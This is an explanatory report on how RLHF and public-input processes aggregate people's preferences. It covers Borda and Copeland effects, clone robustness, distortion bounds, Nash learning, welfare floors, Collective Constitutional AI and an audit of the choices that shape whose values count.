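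The third step can turn small gaps in reward into large gaps in how often the chatbot gives each answer. In its standard form, training multiplies the chance of each answer by exp(*b* × reward), where *b* is how strongly developers train for reward. If the chatbot starts by giving the three answers equally often, then at *b* = 1 it recommends S 44 percent of the time, Z 33 percent and M 23 percent. At *b* = 10 it recommends S 95 percent of the time and M about once in a thousand answers.

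Developers can also change the rule without noticing, through a step that looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers have several people judge the same pair and keep only the majority's pick. This replaces Borda's method with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Z wins both of its contests, so it now comes first.

### Broad approval and strong feelings

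Under Borda's method, an answer scores well if many people rank it fairly high. With ten answers, one that everybody ranks second wins 89 percent of its comparisons, while one that half the people rank first and the other half last wins only 50 percent. Critics say this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. That may be a good tradeoff for a chatbot that gives everyone the same reply to a question about etiquette.

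But an option can have a high average rank without being acceptable to everyone. M is the only option that nobody in the nature example scores below 5, yet it has the lowest reward of the three because the 49 nature supporters put it just below S. RLHF also falls short of deep democracy's aim, because people's picks reveal little about how much they care and the method doesn't guarantee the animal advocate anything. In this example RLHF does choose the option with the highest total score, but only because M is on the list.

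### Three failures to test for

Borda's method lets other options affect how two options compare, and language models make this worse because they produce the same answer in many wordings. In the nature example, S has a higher reward than Z only if more than one in 24 of the answers that people compare recommends M. If the chatbot rarely recommends M, Z wins. So the outcome can change with what the untrained model happens to write, even if nobody's preferences do.

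*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) turns this into a requirement. If someone adds a near-copy of an answer, the copy should get almost the same reward as the original, and the other rewards should hardly change. The paper shows that the standard method doesn't meet this requirement. Developers can check their own systems by adding paraphrases of one answer to the data, refitting the reward model and seeing which rewards change.

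A second failure is that a real reward model can score one answer above another that everyone prefers. Borda's method always respects unanimous preferences, but a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared. It therefore computes rewards from features of the answer, using the same weights for every answer. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best fit can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more flexible models.

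For example, four plans for a planet differ in how wild they are and how much shelter they give animals.

| Plan | Shelter | Wildness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 6 |

Sixty people gain 1.1 points for each unit of wildness and lose 1 for each unit of shelter. The other forty gain 1.1 for shelter and lose 1 for wildness. Plan B has a little more of both than plan A, so everyone slightly prefers B to A. The sixty rank the plans D, C, B, A, and the forty rank them B, A, C, D.

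If everyone compares every pair, the best-fitting reward is roughly −0.12 for each unit of shelter and +0.02 for each unit of wildness, so B scores lower than A. This happens because D beats the others by 60 to 40, the same margin by which C beats A, although D is six units wilder. Picks don't show how large a preference is, so the fit spreads that margin over six units and gives each unit very little weight. The pair on which everyone agrees differs too little in its features to correct the weights.

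People seldom agree completely, so the practical damage may be small. But developers can easily check by collecting the pairs on which all their raters agreed and counting how often the reward model disagrees with the raters.

The third test measures how much welfare the method loses. Gölz and colleagues divide the average value people could get from the best available policy by the average value they get from the policy the method produces. They define distortion as the highest this ratio can be for any population. In the nature example, if the method picks Z instead of S, the ratio is 740 to 310, or about 2.4.

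The bounds depend on η, the measure of how closely people's picks follow their preferences. At η = 10, somebody who prefers an option by a tenth of the 0-to-1 scale picks it 73 percent of the time. The earlier lower bound of about η/2, for one comparison per person, is a bound on distortion, and its exact form is

(η/2) × (1 + *e*^−η)/(1 − *e*^−η),

which is 1.08 at η = 1 and 5 at η = 10. For RLHF with no limit on how far the chatbot can move from the original model, the worst case is at least about η when η is large, and at most some multiple of η². With such a limit, which developers normally impose, it can grow exponentially with η. If they don't sample the two answers in each pair independently, there may be no bound at all.

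RLHF pools everyone's answers, and the lower bound still applies to it however many comparisons each person makes. According to Gölz and colleagues, the same concern applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank AI models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes.

These are worst cases, and a developer can't observe a real system's distortion from picks alone. To estimate it, they would need to ask a sample of people for ratings and compare the average rating of the chatbot's answers with the average rating of the best alternatives. This again raises the question of whether one person's 8 means the same as another's.

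### Repairs and their costs

To handle near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by how unusual it is. They treat the possible answers as points in a space, pick points at random and assign each to the nearest answer in the data. An answer's weight is the share of points it gets, so thirty paraphrases of Z share roughly the weight that one would have had. M's weight then no longer depends on how often the chatbot suggests it, and S can win again.

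The drawback is that someone must decide which answers are similar. A text recommending S and a text recommending M might differ by only a clause about animal suffering, yet the advocate scores them 0 and 9. If the similarity measure reflects wording more than meaning, it will rate the two texts as nearly the same, even though they differ on the choice she cares about most.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces rewards with a game between two versions of the chatbot. Each version gives an answer, and the version whose answer people prefer wins. Training searches for a version that no other version beats more than half the time. For a single question with a fixed list of answers, that version picks its answer using the maximal lottery from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, so it always gives the answer that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one.

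Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's worst-case distortion matches the lower bound, about η/2, even when developers limit how far the chatbot can move. This guarantee is strong, but it concerns the worst population, which may not be the actual one. If the hundred people always pick what they prefer, Nash learning chooses Z, which has the lowest total score, while RLHF chooses S. But if the choices are noisy, and the nearly indifferent people pick Z over S less than 98 percent of the time, Nash learning also chooses S. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change Nash learning's result, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are.

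A chatbot can sometimes avoid the compromise by giving different people different answers. Suppose users are split evenly between two answers, and each user gets 1 point for the answer they want and 0 for the other. Any single policy for all users gives an average of half a point, while a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can give everyone a full point. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method for this that works even when groups overlap, described in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Each group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives to the population as a whole, and a group whose members nearly all share a favourite does much better.

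They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and the remaining ratings to measure welfare. For the worst-served group, the best single policy for that group was 1.08 times as good as what their method provided, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning. The method needs a list of groups in advance, and small groups need more data. It also suits choices about coffee much better than choices about planets, because if an AI recommends S to the nature supporters and Z to everybody else, people still have to decide between S and Z.

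### Turning limits on harm into weights

A designer may want to guarantee that nobody does too badly from decisions that everyone has to share. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to build this guarantee into training in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's values are a weighted sum of known features, and they summarise a model by its impact, which is how much of each feature its decisions deliver on average compared with choosing at random. To calculate a person's welfare, they multiply the person's weight on each feature by the model's impact on that feature and add up the results.

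If developers train on the same mix of questions that the model later faces, standard RLHF has the same average impact as picking one of the raters at random for each question and copying their choice. This is consistent with the result about Borda's method because the two results describe different uses of the same rewards. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer follows the Borda ranking, while one that varies its answers as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts behaves, on average, like a randomly chosen rater.

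Letting a random rater decide gives nobody a reason to lie, like the random dictator discussed earlier. But it can lose nearly all the available welfare when a few people care a great deal and the majority mildly disagrees. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss, compared with maximising total welfare, in four datasets of real choices and didn't find this worst case in any of them. The loss was 16 percent for choices about who should get a kidney, 26 percent for chatbot answers, 31 percent for distributing donated food and 42 percent for trolley problems.

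To limit harm, the designer sets a floor for each person's welfare and maximises the total subject to those floors. The solution is the same as maximising

Σ (*w*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s welfare, *w*ᵢ is their ordinary weight, and *e*ᵢ is an extra weight that is zero for everyone who is above their floor anyway. A moral limit therefore becomes a set of training weights.

In the nature example, suppose a rule guarantees the animal advocate at least 4.5 points, even though she is a minority of one, and society can divide the planets. The best plan then protects animals on half of the planets and leaves the rest wild, for a total of 720 instead of 740. Counting her as about 5.4 people, the weight at which S and M tie, results in the same plan.

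The researchers tried this with 2,387 people whose ratings of chatbot answers are in the Community Alignment dataset. Under RLHF, a random rater and plain addition, some people ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. With floors, nobody fell below the limit. Average welfare dropped as the floors rose, and most of that drop came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet. Everyone else would have been better off without those people in the data, so protecting them will tempt a majority to leave them out.

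The same method works for groups if it uses the group's average values, though an average can hide a member who does very badly. Floors also give people a reason to exaggerate how much a decision would hurt them. The guarantee covers only the features in the model, so if nobody has included animal suffering, the advocate can fall far below her floor without anyone noticing. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors.

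### Asking the public for principles

Some developers have asked the public directly how an AI should behave. In the best-documented attempt, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles for a chatbot from 1,002 American adults (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Anthropic already trained its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

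Software then grouped participants who voted alike, and found two groups. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did. Statements that scored above about 0.72 went into the public constitution.

Anthropic trained one model on this constitution and another on its own constitution. The first model showed less bias than the second on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Asked about a contentious topic, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the second model refused. These results don't show that the first model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution.

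*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. If both groups agree with a statement equally often, about 85 percent of each must support it for it to be adopted. Multiplying the groups' support works a little like the Nash product, since a statement that one group entirely rejects scores zero. But this protects only minorities that the software identifies as groups. If a tenth of the population, spread across both groups, unanimously rejected a principle, it could still be adopted.

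Suppose people in the nature example agree with any option they score at 5 or more, and the software separates the nature supporters from everybody else. M scores 1, Z scores 0, and S scores 0.98, because the advocate is only one of 51 people in her group. S and M both pass, so the constitution would require the AI both to leave wild nature alone and to intervene in it. If the software put the advocate in her own group, S would score 0.

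OpenAI has since tried something similar. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they didn't. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind. Starting from an existing document makes changes easier to carry out, but it makes the company's text the baseline, and principles that nobody at the company thought of are less likely to come up.

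### How much power the public gets

A fair rule for combining votes achieves little if the developer can ignore the result. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over to the public. At level 0 the organisation decides alone. At level 1 a public process informs its decision, and at level 2 the process's decision takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. From level 3 the result is binding. At level 4 binding processes also start automatically under agreed conditions, such as the release of a new model, and at level 5 the public system decides when and how to use such processes.

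On this scale, Collective Constitutional AI reached level 1. Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a model it released, but had not committed to using any. Meta's Community Forums, which gather a representative group of people to discuss AI, are also at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public.

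The Oversight Board shows why Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately from power. Binding an organisation to a badly made decision can be worse than leaving it free. To assess quality, they ask, for instance, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can understand it. Their questions don't cover how the process should combine conflicting preferences, so a system at level 5 could still settle everything by majority vote and give the hundred people Z.

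### An audit of seven choices

The table turns the choices in this report into questions about an existing system.

| Choice | Question to ask | Sign that somebody made it silently | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Whose answers are in the data, and whom does the system affect? | No account of how people joined | People who are easy to recruit |
| Which values | Are these first reactions or considered views? | Nobody could revise an answer | Whoever shaped the first impressions |
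| How to learn them | Can the data show how much people care? | Developers store only which answer won | People with mild preferences |
| How to combine them | What happens when people disagree? | Disagreement counts as noise, or only majority picks remain | Majorities, and whoever supplies the options |
| Baseline | Gains and losses compared with what? | An existing model or text is the unexplained starting point | Its authors |
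| Honest reports | Could people gain by exaggerating, copying answers or voting as a bloc? | No tests with false or duplicate input | Organised groups |
| What to decide together | Who set the agenda, and who can overrule the result? | Topics disappear before anyone votes | The developer |

Collective Constitutional AI does well on openness because Huang and colleagues published their data and listed many of their decisions. The audit still shows that several of their decisions favoured some people over others.

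They matched participants to the American adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. They also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without the screening had produced poor data. They thought this would cause little bias, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But the screening gave more influence to people who already followed AI, and some of the 42 percent who hadn't heard of ChatGPT will have to live with AI systems that others shaped.

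Each person cast about 38 votes on average, while 275 statements remained after moderation, so most people never saw most of the statements. The votes recorded whether people agreed but not how strongly, which helps people with mild preferences.

The rule for combining votes was explicit and had a clear purpose, but the number of groups came from the software, and that number matters a great deal. A bloc whose members all vote the same way is more likely to become a group, and a single group can block any statement. Participants had little reason to vote as a bloc in 2023, but they would have more if the result were binding on a powerful AI.

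Duplicates were less of a problem because participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, and the researchers merged similar statements by hand so that repeating an idea gave it no extra weight. Merging serves the same purpose as the uniqueness weights of Procaccia and colleagues, but relies on human judgement instead of a formula.

Seven of the 21 statements that participants saw at the start came directly from Anthropic's existing constitution, though the researchers doubt that this affected the result much. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers limited the public constitution to the 95 most widely supported ideas from the public, partly so that the training would work without changes. A longer list would have included less popular principles, so the limit favoured consensus over minority concerns.

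The developer influenced the agenda more than any other part of the process. Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because chatbots then couldn't report anything, which was reasonable for a research model in 2023. AI agents can now send emails and use other software, so the same statement would raise a real and divisive question, and the moderators would decide whether the public gets to answer it.
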